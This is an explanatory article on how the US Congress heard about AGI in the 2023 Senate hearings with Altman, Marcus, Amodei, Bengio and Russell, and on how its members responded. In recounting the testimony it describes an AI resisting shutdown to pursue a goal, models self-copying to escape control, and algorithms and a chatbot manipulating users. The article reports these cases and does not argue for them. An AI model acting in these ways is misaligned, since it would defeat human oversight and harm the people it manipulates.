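# AGI in the US Congress: from the 2023 hearings to the call for a Manhattan Project

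## What AGI means, and how Congress hears about technology

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all intellectual work, though definitions differ in detail. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, say they aim to build it. From May 2023, academic scientists, former laboratory staff and executives of such companies told the US Congress when they thought AI might match human ability. In 2024, bipartisan groups in the Senate and the House each published a report on AI. That November, a commission that advises Congress recommended a government race to AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

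None of this shows that legislators expected AGI soon. Congress hears many witnesses on many subjects, and most of what they recommend never becomes law. Whether members took the prospect seriously depends partly on what people meant by "AGI", and mostly on what members did after hearing about it.

### Definitions

AI researchers have long separated narrow AI, which excels at specific tasks, from general AI, which would have the flexibility and adaptability of human intelligence. AI100's *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a long-running Stanford University study of the field, drew this distinction in 2021 and classified every leading application of the day as narrow. People who accept the distinction still disagree about how to tell when a system has become general.

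OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI by the work it can do. Its 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024), a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, explained this to senators as AI that could act on its own over long periods and do most of the jobs that humans can do. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* (2026) instead defines AGI by mental ability, as AI that matches or surpasses human capabilities across virtually all cognitive tasks, and can carry what it knows from one field to another and solve new problems without being reprogrammed for each task.

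These sound like two descriptions of the same thing, but a single system could meet the first and fail the second. Suppose a company trains a system on detailed records of the jobs that exist today. The system keeps accounts, writes software, settles insurance claims and drives trucks, all without supervision and all better than the people who used to do it, and these jobs together make up most of the economy by value. Now somebody invents a card game and explains the rules. A ten-year-old picks it up in an afternoon. The system never does, because nothing in its training resembles the game and it cannot learn from a handful of examples. By OpenAI's definition this is AGI, since "most" work leaves room for gaps. By the cognitive definition it is a very profitable collection of narrow skills. (The mismatch can also run the other way. A system with no body might equal people at every mental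 task, and whether it then outperforms them at most valuable work depends on how much of that work is physical.)

Two witnesses can give Congress different years for AGI even if they agree about everything AI will be able to do in each of the next ten years, because one defines AGI as AI that can do most jobs and the other as AI with no remaining mental weakness. OpenAI has not kept to a single wording either. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", but doesn't say how to measure this. In 2024 the Senate's working group on AI asked for a better definition. By April 2026 OpenAI had a new set of company principles that gave AGI less weight than its charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

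Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, while AGI is measured against ordinary human competence. Speakers in Washington do not always distinguish the two. MeriTalk reported in November 2024 that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, and had added that they would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence.

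An AGI timeline is a forecast of when somebody will build AGI. It can be a date, a range of dates or a probability, and confusing these changes the meaning. Saunders told senators he found it plausible that somebody could build AGI "in as little as three years", which is the early end of a range. Someone could hold this view and still think fifteen years most likely, so it would be wrong to report his statement as a prediction of AGI in 2027.

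### How Congress takes advice

Hearings are the most visible way Congress learns about technology. A committee invites witnesses, who normally submit a written statement, give a shorter version aloud and then answer members' questions. The chair may put them under oath, which gives some assurance that they believe their forecasts, but not that the forecasts are right. The written record can also include material that witnesses choose to attach. Saunders, for example, attached the text of an open letter that he and other AI company employees had signed. The letter therefore reached the committee, but its inclusion in the record doesn't show that any senator read it.

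Members also attend closed briefings, where officials can discuss classified material and participants can speak more freely. The nine AI Insight Forums that senators held in autumn 2023 were similarly private, but not classified. The public usually learns little of what is said at such meetings, so members may be better informed, or more worried, than their public remarks suggest. Outside organisations also hold their own events near the legislators they hope to reach. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) came out of a forum that the federation and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, convened inside the Capitol in September 2025. Meeting in the Capitol gives such an event some standing, but both organisations are private and the resulting policy options were theirs.

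In a working group or task force, legislators study a subject themselves and publish their conclusions. Because the report is in the members' own words, it is better evidence of their thinking than any testimony. It has no legal force, however, and can only encourage Congress to act. For example, the research organisation SSTI wrote in its summary of the House task force's December 2024 report that the report "encourages" Congress to continue funding research.

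Congress can also delegate the study to an appointed commission. The most important example before 2023 is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, the same statute that gave federal law its first definition of AI. According to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, Congress and the executive branch nominated fifteen commissioners, including technologists, business executives, academics and national security professionals. They held five public plenary sessions, with about fifteen hours of deliberation in all, and sent recommendations and draft legislative text to the President and Congress. Congress wrote a number of those recommendations into the defence act for fiscal year 2021. A commission can therefore shape legislation, but its recommendations remain advice unless Congress enacts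 them.

Lastly, members have their own research staff, the Congressional Research Service, which provides reports, briefings and expert contacts to committees and members of both parties, at their direction. Its *Artificial Intelligence* lists what it offers on the subject, from overviews of the technology to material on legal issues and executive branch actions.

None of these channels commits a legislator to anything. A senator can chair a hearing on AGI, sign a report that discusses it, receive a commission's recommendation to build it, and still vote against every related bill. Congress binds itself and others by passing laws. A government programme ordinarily needs both an authorization, which permits it, and an appropriation, which funds it, and Congress can pass the first without ever passing the second.

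### What members had in front of them before and during 2023

The commission's final report is the natural baseline, because it was the most thorough advice on AI that Congress had ever ordered. It dealt mainly with the AI of the day. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) described a plan to make the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025. Bajraktari's *Letter from the Executive Director* listed three points, none about AGI, on which nearly all of the commission's partners agreed: AI is enormously powerful, the country urgently needed to invest more in it, and democratic principles should guide its use. The summary of the chapter on trust, NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, covers brittle classifiers, bias, testing standards and staffing, but does not raise the possibility of machines with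 general human ability.

AGI came up in the background chapter that precedes the sixteen chapters of recommendations. In a January 2021 draft of the report, NSCAI wrote that some researchers used the term for the goal of extending AI beyond narrow areas of expertise. It noted a debate over whether general ability would come from particular breakthroughs or from gradually widening existing skills. It said either route required significant progress in several fields, including commonsense reasoning, where the best systems still fell short of people. NSCAI considered breakthroughs "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but said the United States should not shy away from working towards systems with more human-like capabilities, whose effects on the economy, society and security would be enormous.

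The commission's draft treated AGI as possible, important and worth pursuing, but placed it far outside the period for which Congress was being asked to plan. The published chapter, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, has the same section heading, "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence", and the same opening sentence on the gap between narrow systems and people. It also contains a warning about forecasts in general. The commissioners observed that five years earlier, few would have predicted systems that write text almost indistinguishable from human prose.

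Some of the people involved soon revised their expectations. Former commission staff joined the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that succeeded the commission. In November 2024, less than four years after the "decades away" estimate, SCSP's *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* anticipated a markedly more powerful form of AI arriving in leaps, some of them within 12 to 18 months, and leading to AGI.

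The Research Service's general overview of AI for the new Congress, *Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), appeared on 4 August 2023, nearly three months after the head of OpenAI had testified in the Senate. The 12-page introduction never mentions AGI. The nearest phrase is "general-purpose AI", but that means a model that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks, whatever its level of ability. Harris, an analyst in science and technology policy at the Service, quoted testimony from the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that AI posed grave security challenges, including new cyber weapons and the design of advanced biological weapons. She also cited a Stanford survey's finding that yearly improvement on many benchmarks "continues to be marginal". The questions she suggested for Congress concerned regulation, oversight, research funding and the workforce. A member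 who relied on this overview alone would have had no reason to ask when machines might equal people. However, the Service publishes a great deal on AI, and its analysts may have discussed AGI with members elsewhere.

### Signs of seriousness

Members of Congress can encounter the idea of AGI in many ways without having to act on it. The responses below are ordered from the weakest sign of engagement to the strongest.

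1. Members hear a claim about AGI. This shows that a witness or adviser had access to them.
2. Members ask about it. Question time in a hearing is short, so a question about timelines displaces a question about something else.
3. Members write it into a report. They now choose the words and put their names to them.
4. Members put it in a bill. They have to turn a concern into duties, powers or a programme that a court or an agency could interpret.
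5. Congress enacts or funds it. Enactment requires agreement between the two chambers and, barring an override of a veto, the President's assent, and an appropriation means spending money that had other possible uses.

The ranking is rough. A bill needs only one sponsor, while a bipartisan report may carry the names of two dozen members, so the number of members who support a step also matters. Sponsors of a bill to fund AGI research also have different aims from sponsors of a bill to restrict it, though either bill would imply that its sponsors thought AGI was a real possibility.

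The first sign, a bare mention, is weak, and not only because committee hearings are polite. AGI is partly a commercial slogan. Bloomberg Government's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) described how a once-fringe idea had become a rallying cry for AI laboratories and now appears in marketing material as well as policy debates. A member who repeats the word may be echoing a witness, expressing doubt, or using it loosely for any impressive AI, and it is hard to tell which because definitions differ.

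Searches of legislative text have the same problem. Harris reported that a database search for bills of the 117th Congress, which sat from January 2021 to January 2023, returned 235 results. Only 75 of those bills focused on AI or machine learning or had provisions on them, and six became law. For the 118th Congress, up to June 2023, the search returned 94 bills, of which 40 met the same test and none had become law. Her counts left out bills that mention AI only in passing, such as in a list of technologies or in the findings before the operative clauses. Even the smaller totals overstate the number of separate proposals, because many of the bills were identical or nearly so. If a search for a term as ordinary as "artificial intelligence" can mislead this much, a count of documents that contain "AGI" deserves at least as much suspicion.

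The scale can also mislead in the other direction. Legislators may act on the dangers of very capable AI without using the term "AGI", for example through export controls or testing rules, and a search for the term would miss them. The lack of an enacted law on AGI is also weak evidence, by itself, of what members believed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as late as June 2025 Congress had enacted no law that established broad authority to regulate AI of any kind, including systems already in everyday use.

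## May 2023: Sam Altman before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held a hearing on AI. The subcommittee's chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, called the hearing the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI". Three witnesses testified under oath: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI methods. Thirteen senators attended, four of them from outside the subcommittee. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), contains the transcript, the prepared statements and the answers the witnesses sent in afterwards.

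OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, but its chief executive hardly used the term. Altman's (2023) prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, mentions AGI only when describing the company's mission and structure. It says OpenAI's charter commits the company to distributing "the benefits of AGI" broadly. According to the transcript, his spoken opening remarks referred instead to "the benefits of AI" and never mentioned AGI, though he or the transcriber may have made a slip.

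### The exchanges about AGI

AGI first came up in answer to a question about employment. Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had earlier called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal said Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. He asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

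Altman had been writing about human extinction, not jobs. The line opens the argument of *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post he published in 2015. In the next sentence, he says that other threats, such as an engineered virus, are more certain to happen but are unlikely to destroy every human being. Altman did not correct the senator, and he answered only the easier of Blumenthal's two questions, the one about jobs. He said that AI would have a significant effect on jobs, that nobody could easily predict its shape, and that people should think of GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature".

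Marcus noticed this and told the subcommittee that he did not think Altman's worst fear was employment, and that Altman had never said what it was. When Blumenthal invited him to respond, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong". He said the harm could happen in many ways but did not name any. The conversation then moved on from extinction, the subject of the sentence Blumenthal had read out, and Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, began his questions.

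In the same exchange Marcus gave the hearing's only figure for when AGI might arrive. He said AGI would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs, but that "we're not that close", despite the media hype. He said the effect on labour would be profound when AGI came, which he put at "maybe let's say it's 50 years". It would be a mistake to record this as a forecast of AGI in 2073, because he had just said that nobody knew whether the effect on jobs would take 10 years or 100, and the 50 seems to be a placeholder.

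Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, was the only senator who used the term AGI. She said she couldn't imagine a licensing scheme that would cover so vast a technology. Altman answered that licensing was meant for the approach to AGI, not for what models could do in 2023. He thought governments should treat AGI as seriously as other very powerful technologies. He did not estimate when AGI would arrive, saying only, "this may take a long time. I'm not sure."

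Hirono agreed with him. "By the time we're talking about AGI, we're talking about major harms", she said, and asked Marcus what kind of regulation could deal with future problems, "especially with AGI". Marcus suggested a system like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which companies would have to show outside scientists that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. But his example, Auto-GPT, was already in circulation. This open-source software gave AI systems access to the internet and to source code. Hirono's time was running out, and she moved on to Montgomery and election fraud.

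John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closest to asking about extinction. He asked the witnesses to assume three things: that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it, deliberately or not, to "kill all of us". What two or three reforms would they make? Because Kennedy offered these as hypotheses, his question does not reveal whether he believed the third. It was also about what people might do with AI, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system, is a different danger. Altman's answer brought that danger in. One test he proposed was whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". Kennedy asked him to send more information and then whether he would be qualified to run the agency he was proposing. ("I love my current job", said Altman.)

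Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, said that nobody could put this genie back in the bottle. Marcus answered that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles", since machines could not yet really improve themselves and were not self-aware. Booker then asked Altman why OpenAI had started as a nonprofit. Altman said that most people at the time had not considered AGI even a respectable possibility, and that this had "shifted a lot". Booker interrupted his explanation of how the technology might transform the world to ask whether OpenAI would ever carry advertising.

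Blumenthal later returned to Marcus's remark about machines that improve themselves, and asked how soon such AI would be practical. Marcus said he had "no idea" when AI might become self-aware, because scientists did not understand self-awareness well enough to predict it. He said much greater self-improvement could come in 2 years or in 20. Neither ability is the same as AGI, and Blumenthal did not ask Altman, who knew more than Marcus about what the leading laboratories were building. Nobody else at the hearing asked when a more advanced kind of AI might arrive.

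Hawley asked Altman whether the signatories of an open letter were right to call for a six-month moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman thought that safety standards and audits mattered more than a pause of a fixed length. He said that OpenAI had waited more than six months before releasing GPT-4, and that "we are not currently training what will be GPT-5" and had no plans to do so within six months. He added that OpenAI saw nothing dangerous enough to stop it from training its next model, so he was not conceding the letter's case. His statement about GPT-5 was sworn testimony about a company's plans, so it carries more weight than a forecast, but it covers one named model over a short period.

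Marcus, who had signed the letter, said he had wanted to draw attention to the problems and did not think a pause was realistic. Blumenthal warned that America's adversaries would carry on regardless. Booker said, "Nobody's pausing."

### What the senators asked about

The table covers the thirteen senators who attended. Each senator counts once under every subject he or she asked a witness about aloud. Opening statements, comments and passing mentions do not count.

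| Subject | Senators who asked | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Hawley, Klobuchar, Coons, Hirono | 4 |
| Privacy and personal data | Blumenthal, Hawley, Blackburn, Ossoff | 4 |
| Legal liability | Durbin, Graham, Hawley | 3 |
| Copyright and payment of creators | Blackburn, Klobuchar | 2 |
| AGI or human extinction | Hirono, Kennedy | 2 |
| Jobs | Blumenthal | 1 |

Blumenthal is the hardest to classify. He quoted a sentence about extinction but turned the question to jobs, and he asked about the timing of self-aware and self-improving machines. Counting him under AGI or extinction would raise the number of senators in that category to three. Either way, nine of the thirteen asked about at least one of the other five subjects. The remaining four were Kennedy; Alex Padilla, who asked about languages other than English; and Booker and Peter Welch, who were mostly interested in corporate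 power and a possible new agency.

A low count does not mean a lack of concern. Jobs come last in the table, though losing them was the chair's biggest nightmare and all three witnesses spoke about them at length. The count also doesn't measure how long each topic was discussed. Lindsey Graham, the South Carolina Republican, spent almost his whole turn on liability and licensing, while Hirono's exchange about AGI took a few sentences.

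On the day of the hearing, Tech Brew (2023) reported that Altman had answered questions on subjects including jobs, advertising, elections, legal liability and music. The headline of the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), published the same day, mentioned election integrity and company liability.

Four senators sent Altman written questions after the hearing: Blumenthal, Kennedy, the Judiciary Committee's chairman Dick Durbin, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had not been at the hearing. None of the questions was about AGI. Tillis and Blumenthal asked about copyright, and Durbin asked about children's mental health, liability and useful regulation in general. Kennedy followed up on his third hypothesis by asking which tests OpenAI used to look for dangerous capabilities, and which ones a model had to pass before release.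 In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) enclosed a report on GPT-4's safety testing and explained that an internal safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones, but he described no fixed list of tests that every model had to pass. Marcus was also asked about copyright, and in *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023) he urged Congress to update laws written before machines could process human work so quickly.

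### The licensing agency

Altman's main proposal was a federal agency that would license AI models above some threshold of capability. A company would need a licence to develop or release such a model, and the agency could revoke it. The model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, and independent experts would check the results. His prepared statement was a little looser, suggesting "licensing or registration". PBS described the proposed agency as US or global. Altman told Durbin that the United States should act first but that only something global would be effective, and he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

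Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any such law would have to define what it regulated, and asked Altman to try. Altman offered two methods. The easier was to set a limit on compute, the amount of computation that goes into a model, and license everything above it. Regulators would have to keep adjusting the limit, for instance by lowering it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred the harder method of listing capabilities and licensing any model that had them. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named the ability to persuade or manipulate people and the ability to help create novel biological agents, and said he was answering off the cuff.

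Neither example requires AGI. A model might help someone design a virus while remaining far below human ability at most intellectual work. This makes the proposal more practical, because an agency could apply such a threshold without settling what AGI means or when it will arrive. But a senator could also support licensing without having any view on AGI. The first example is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement to Hirono that licensing was not for existing models, because a persuasion threshold, read literally, might well have covered GPT-4. Altman had already named the ability of existing models to manipulate and persuade as one of his greatest concerns before the next election, and Marcus had drawn attention to an unpublished paper on how chatbots change their users' opinions.

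Graham liked the idea of a licensing agency. He said nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and he wanted an agency that could put a careless AI company out of business. Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology by itself and "absolutely" had to create an agency. Marcus wanted a Cabinet-level organisation, an FDA-style review of any product to be released to 100 million people, and the power to recall it later. Because the review would depend on the number of users, it would cover a popular chatbot that gave bad medical advice even if the chatbot was not especially capable.

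Montgomery disagreed. When Graham asked whether the country needed an agency, she said, "I don't think so", though she allowed that some AI tools might need licences. IBM favoured what it called precision regulation, which would set rules for particular uses of AI, such as elections, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Under this approach, existing regulators could begin at once. The approach is hard to apply to AGI, because a system that can do almost anything has no particular use to regulate. Hirono made a similar objection about the chatbots of 2023, since the same tool can be used to write jokes or to commit election fraud. Montgomery softened later in the hearing, answering "Oh, absolutely" when Booker asked whether she could at least envision the need for a specialised agency.

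Other senators doubted that an agency would work. Durbin worried it would have no power over AI from abroad. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, said Congress could create ten agencies and the companies' scientists would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. Hawley thought industries usually end up controlling their regulators, and preferred to let people who had been harmed sue. Marcus replied that litigation could take a decade or more, and Hawley questioned whether Congress would be any faster. Blumenthal and Hawley still included a licensing body in the legislative framework they put forward that September.

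### Would licensing protect OpenAI?

A company that asks for licensing invites the suspicion that it expects to get a licence and hopes its competitors won't. When Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Marcus said that a badly designed regime might do little except "keep out the little players", because only large companies could afford to comply. Blumenthal also cautioned that rules can help "the big guys to get bigger".

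Altman had made much the same point to Welch a moment earlier, and had offered the threshold as the solution. He said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others at the front. Start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects would still have lighter duties, because small models can also do harm, but would not need to go through intensive licensing. When Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman added that few companies could afford to train the most advanced models anyway, and that one benefit was that the government would have fewer companies to watch.

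This is a fair answer for small companies that intend to stay small, but it does much less for a well-funded newcomer that wants to overtake OpenAI. Such a company would have to go through licensing just as it became a serious rival. Much also depends on who writes the tests. Altman had offered to send Kennedy's office OpenAI's ideas for them, and the names of people qualified to run the agency. No senator objected, although Hawley later complained about captured agencies in general. In his written answers five weeks later, Altman still listed the burden on smaller firms and the definition of the models that would need a licence among the "many open questions".

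### Did the senators engage with AGI?

The senators thought AI was urgent. Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, expected the consequences of generative AI to exceed those of social media "by orders of magnitude". Senators of both parties kept comparing AI to social media, which Congress had failed to regulate in time, and they did not want to fail again. The comparison was a sound reason to move quickly, but it directed their attention to the kinds of harm social media had done, such as election lies, lost privacy and damage to children. It gave them no reason to ask what happens when machines can do most human work.

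The witnesses gave senators little reason to pursue AGI. Marcus said it was not close, Montgomery called AI "just a tool", and Altman declined to guess at a date. Near the end, Altman said it had been "appropriate" to spend most of the hearing on current risks, though he also wanted time for the challenges of more capable systems, which were "maybe not super far" away. Still, the senators had the head of OpenAI under oath for almost three hours, and nobody asked him what he meant by AGI, when he expected it, or how anyone would know that it had arrived. The hearing reached the second rung on the ladder of seriousness set out earlier, where members ask about AGI, mainly through Hirono's questions.

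Blumenthal may have thought more about the dangers of advanced AI than his question about jobs suggests. In reply to Altman's closing remark, he said that he agreed, having talked to Altman privately, and that the danger from more capable AI "certainly may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". He also said that classified briefings on AI "have abounded" for members of the Armed Services Committee, on which he sat. The public transcript does not show what he heard from Altman in private or in the briefings.

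## July to September 2023: senators ask when human-level AI will come

The Judiciary subcommittee returned to AI on 25 July 2023, four days after seven leading companies announced voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal called them a start, but "unspecific and unenforceable", and said he wanted to move from principles to laws. His three witnesses all took the idea of human-level AI seriously. Dario Amodei was the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and had worked at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's top prize, for his work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, had spent a decade studying how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Five senators attended, compared with thirteen in May,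 and four of the five asked questions.

Nobody had asked Altman when AGI would arrive, and the transcript published by the Senate Judiciary Committee shows that nobody directly asked these witnesses either. They volunteered forecasts, and Blumenthal added his own, but the forecasts were about different events.

| Speaker | Event | Time given |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI can supply all the missing steps for a large-scale biological attack | "Substantial risk" in 2 to 3 years, without safeguards |
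| Amodei | AI becomes truly autonomous | Later than that, but perhaps not by much |
| Bengio | AI equals or beats people at most cognitive tasks | A few years to a couple of decades |
| Russell | AI matches or exceeds people in every relevant dimension | No date of his own |
| Blumenthal | "Superhuman AI" | "perhaps just a couple of years away" |

### Amodei's forecast about biological weapons

In his written testimony, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. Short-term risks, which existing systems already posed or soon would, were privacy, copyright, bias, factual accuracy and misinformation. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, once AI was good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it on a large scale. Long-term risks would come as AI gained autonomy and could act directly on the outside world, and at the extreme they included a threat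 to all of humanity. He admitted that employment did not fit neatly into any one category.

Amodei thought the long-term risks were "at least potentially real" but too abstract for legislators to address directly. He thought work on nearer dangers would serve as practice for dealing with them. He therefore steered the senators towards medium-term risks and away from AGI, a term that does not appear in his written statement.

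Amodei based his estimate of two to three years on the growth in inputs to AI systems. He wrote that one could roughly measure a system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling about once a year. Together, these rates imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year. Two years at the lower rate would give an increase of about 30 times, and three years at the higher rate an increase of 8,000 times. Amodei had helped to document the trend at OpenAI in 2018 and had watched it continue since. But the trend is mostly in inputs and doesn't by itself show which abilities a model will have after a thirtyfold increase, so he also needed evidence about biology.

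Amodei explained that some steps in making a biological weapon require specialised knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in a textbook. He did not name the steps in public but offered senators a private briefing. Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether existing AI systems could fill in some of the harder steps. They could, but only "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces, giving many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack. In writing, he made this conditional on a lack of "appropriate guardrails and mitigations", but he left that condition out of his spoken statement.

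The senators had to take much of this on trust, because Amodei gave no success rates and did not say how much further a novice would get with an AI system than without one. Blumenthal, who had discussed the tests with him beforehand, recalled that another company had used graduate students as testers, and asked whether the law should require testers to be qualified. Amodei broadly agreed, but wanted rules that could change when testers found that a trusted test did not work.

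Russell's written testimony provided some independent evidence. It described an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots, within an hour, suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students and explained how someone might obtain them. The passage he quoted does not show whether the students could have found the same material with a search engine. Amodei's study was more relevant because it examined knowledge that a search engine cannot supply, but he had published far less of it.

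Like the capability thresholds Altman had proposed for licensing in May, Amodei's biology forecast is about one dangerous capability, not AGI. An AI system would only have to match human specialists in a small part of one science. The forecast also doesn't involve loss of control, since the person would be using the AI as he or she wished. Amodei's broader prediction comes closer to AGI. He said that within the same two to three years AI "may facilitate extraordinary insights" across much of science and engineering, though "facilitate" could still mean that human scientists do most of the work.

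In his answers to questions, Amodei gave separate timelines for autonomous models and biology. He said that the risks from truly autonomous models were more than two to three years away, but "might not be a whole lot more than that". Near the end of the hearing, he said that, given his biology forecast, Congress should aim to have restraints in place by 2025 or 2026, and that there was "maybe even some chance of 2024".

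Some press coverage mixed up Amodei's testimony with Bengio's. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reported that Amodei had warned that AI was much closer than anticipated to overtaking human intelligence, and even to helping produce weapons of mass destruction. The claim about human intelligence sounds much more like Bengio. The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported more carefully that Amodei considered AI not yet capable of helping to build a biological weapon. However, its headline overstated the senators' focus on biological attack, since Blumenthal was the only senator who raised it.

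### Bengio revises his estimate

Bengio gave the hearing's only forecast of human-level AI, which he defined as AI "comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks". This is close to the cognitive definition of AGI. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) recalled that he used to think it could plausibly take a few decades to a century. He now thought a few years to a couple of decades was plausible, so the longest time in his new range was about the same as the shortest in his old one.

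The performance of systems such as ChatGPT had changed Bengio's mind. He wrote that combining a method that was not itself revolutionary with enormous amounts of data and computation had produced a leap that he and many other experts had not expected. People could now find it hard to tell in a text chat whether they were talking to a machine, a milestone for AI that Alan Turing had proposed in 1950. Bengio thought that researchers had mostly worked out the principles of intuitive intelligence but still lacked parts of the reasoning needed for human-level AI. His own research suggested to him that they could be close to a breakthrough.

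Bengio attributed the same new range to Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, with whom he had shared the Turing Award, and named them again in the version of his statement that he posted on his website. By his account, their reasons differed. Hinton thought researchers probably already had all the necessary ingredients, while LeCun shared Bengio's view that some were missing.

Experts who failed to foresee ChatGPT may not be much better at foreseeing what comes after it, so their surprise is a better reason to distrust their old forecasts than to trust their new ones. Bengio acknowledged this at the hearing, where he said that research was "impossible to predict" and that human-level AI could take a couple of decades. He focused on the early end of his range because, if human-level AI came within five years, scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably not have enough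 time to prepare.

Bengio expected AI to surpass human intelligence. He argued that a machine working on the same principles would probably do so because computers can learn from many sources at once and share the results, and people can copy a program almost indefinitely. He saw "a significant probability that superhuman AI is just a few years away", and thought that loss of control could emerge just as soon. He described how an AI system given a goal might work out that it cannot achieve the goal if someone switches it off. It would then treat staying on as part of the task, which would put it in conflict with anyone who tried to switch it off, even if nobody had programmed it with a survival instinct. This would require an AI that can plan, understand its own situation and act in the world. Bengio pointed to Auto-GPT as a sign of how easily people could turn a chatbot into something that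 acts online without supervision.

Amodei told Blumenthal that systems like Auto-GPT were "not particularly effective" yet and did not pose much danger, though they showed where the technology was heading.

### Russell's argument about control

Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, defined AGI as machines that match or exceed human capabilities "in every relevant dimension". This is a harder test than Bengio's "most cognitive tasks", so a system could meet Bengio's definition years before it met Russell's. Russell reported other people's estimates without giving his own. Hinton's was 5 to 20 years, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would not be surprised by "something like AGI or AGI-like in the next decade". Russell added that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year felt that AGI was much closer than previously thought.

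Russell was more sceptical than this list suggests. He considered large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, to be only one component of AGI, and doubted that more data and computing power would be enough to produce the rest. In 2023 LLMs made mistakes when adding long numbers, had no memory beyond the text they were processing, and could not deliberate at length before answering. Russell thought researchers still needed several conceptual breakthroughs, including a consistent internal model of the world, cumulative learning and discovery, and the ability to plan over long periods. He didn't think anyone could predict when these would come.

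To explain why Congress should act regardless, Russell told a story about nuclear physics. In a speech on 11 September 1933, Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read a report of the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible. It doesn't make AGI more likely, and experts have also promised breakthroughs that never came. But Russell concluded only that it is better to prepare early and find there was time to spare than to prepare too late.

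Russell's testimony was mainly about control. Engineers normally build a machine to pursue an objective and then give it one. If they specify the objective badly, the machine pursues the wrong thing, and the more capable it is, the more damage it does. Russell called this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. He gave the example of social media, where companies trained algorithms to maximise clicks and, in his view, the algorithms learned to do this by manipulating users.

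LLMs add a difficulty because their makers do not know what objectives they have. People write to persuade, sell, win office or find a spouse, and Russell thought a model trained to imitate human writing might pick up such goals. He cited a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist at length that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. But Russell also noted that a model may try to convince one user that global warming is a threat and another that it is a hoax, depending on the conversation. This suggests that a chatbot's goals are temporary, unlike a lasting plan to take power. He worried about what happens when more capable systems are equally opaque.

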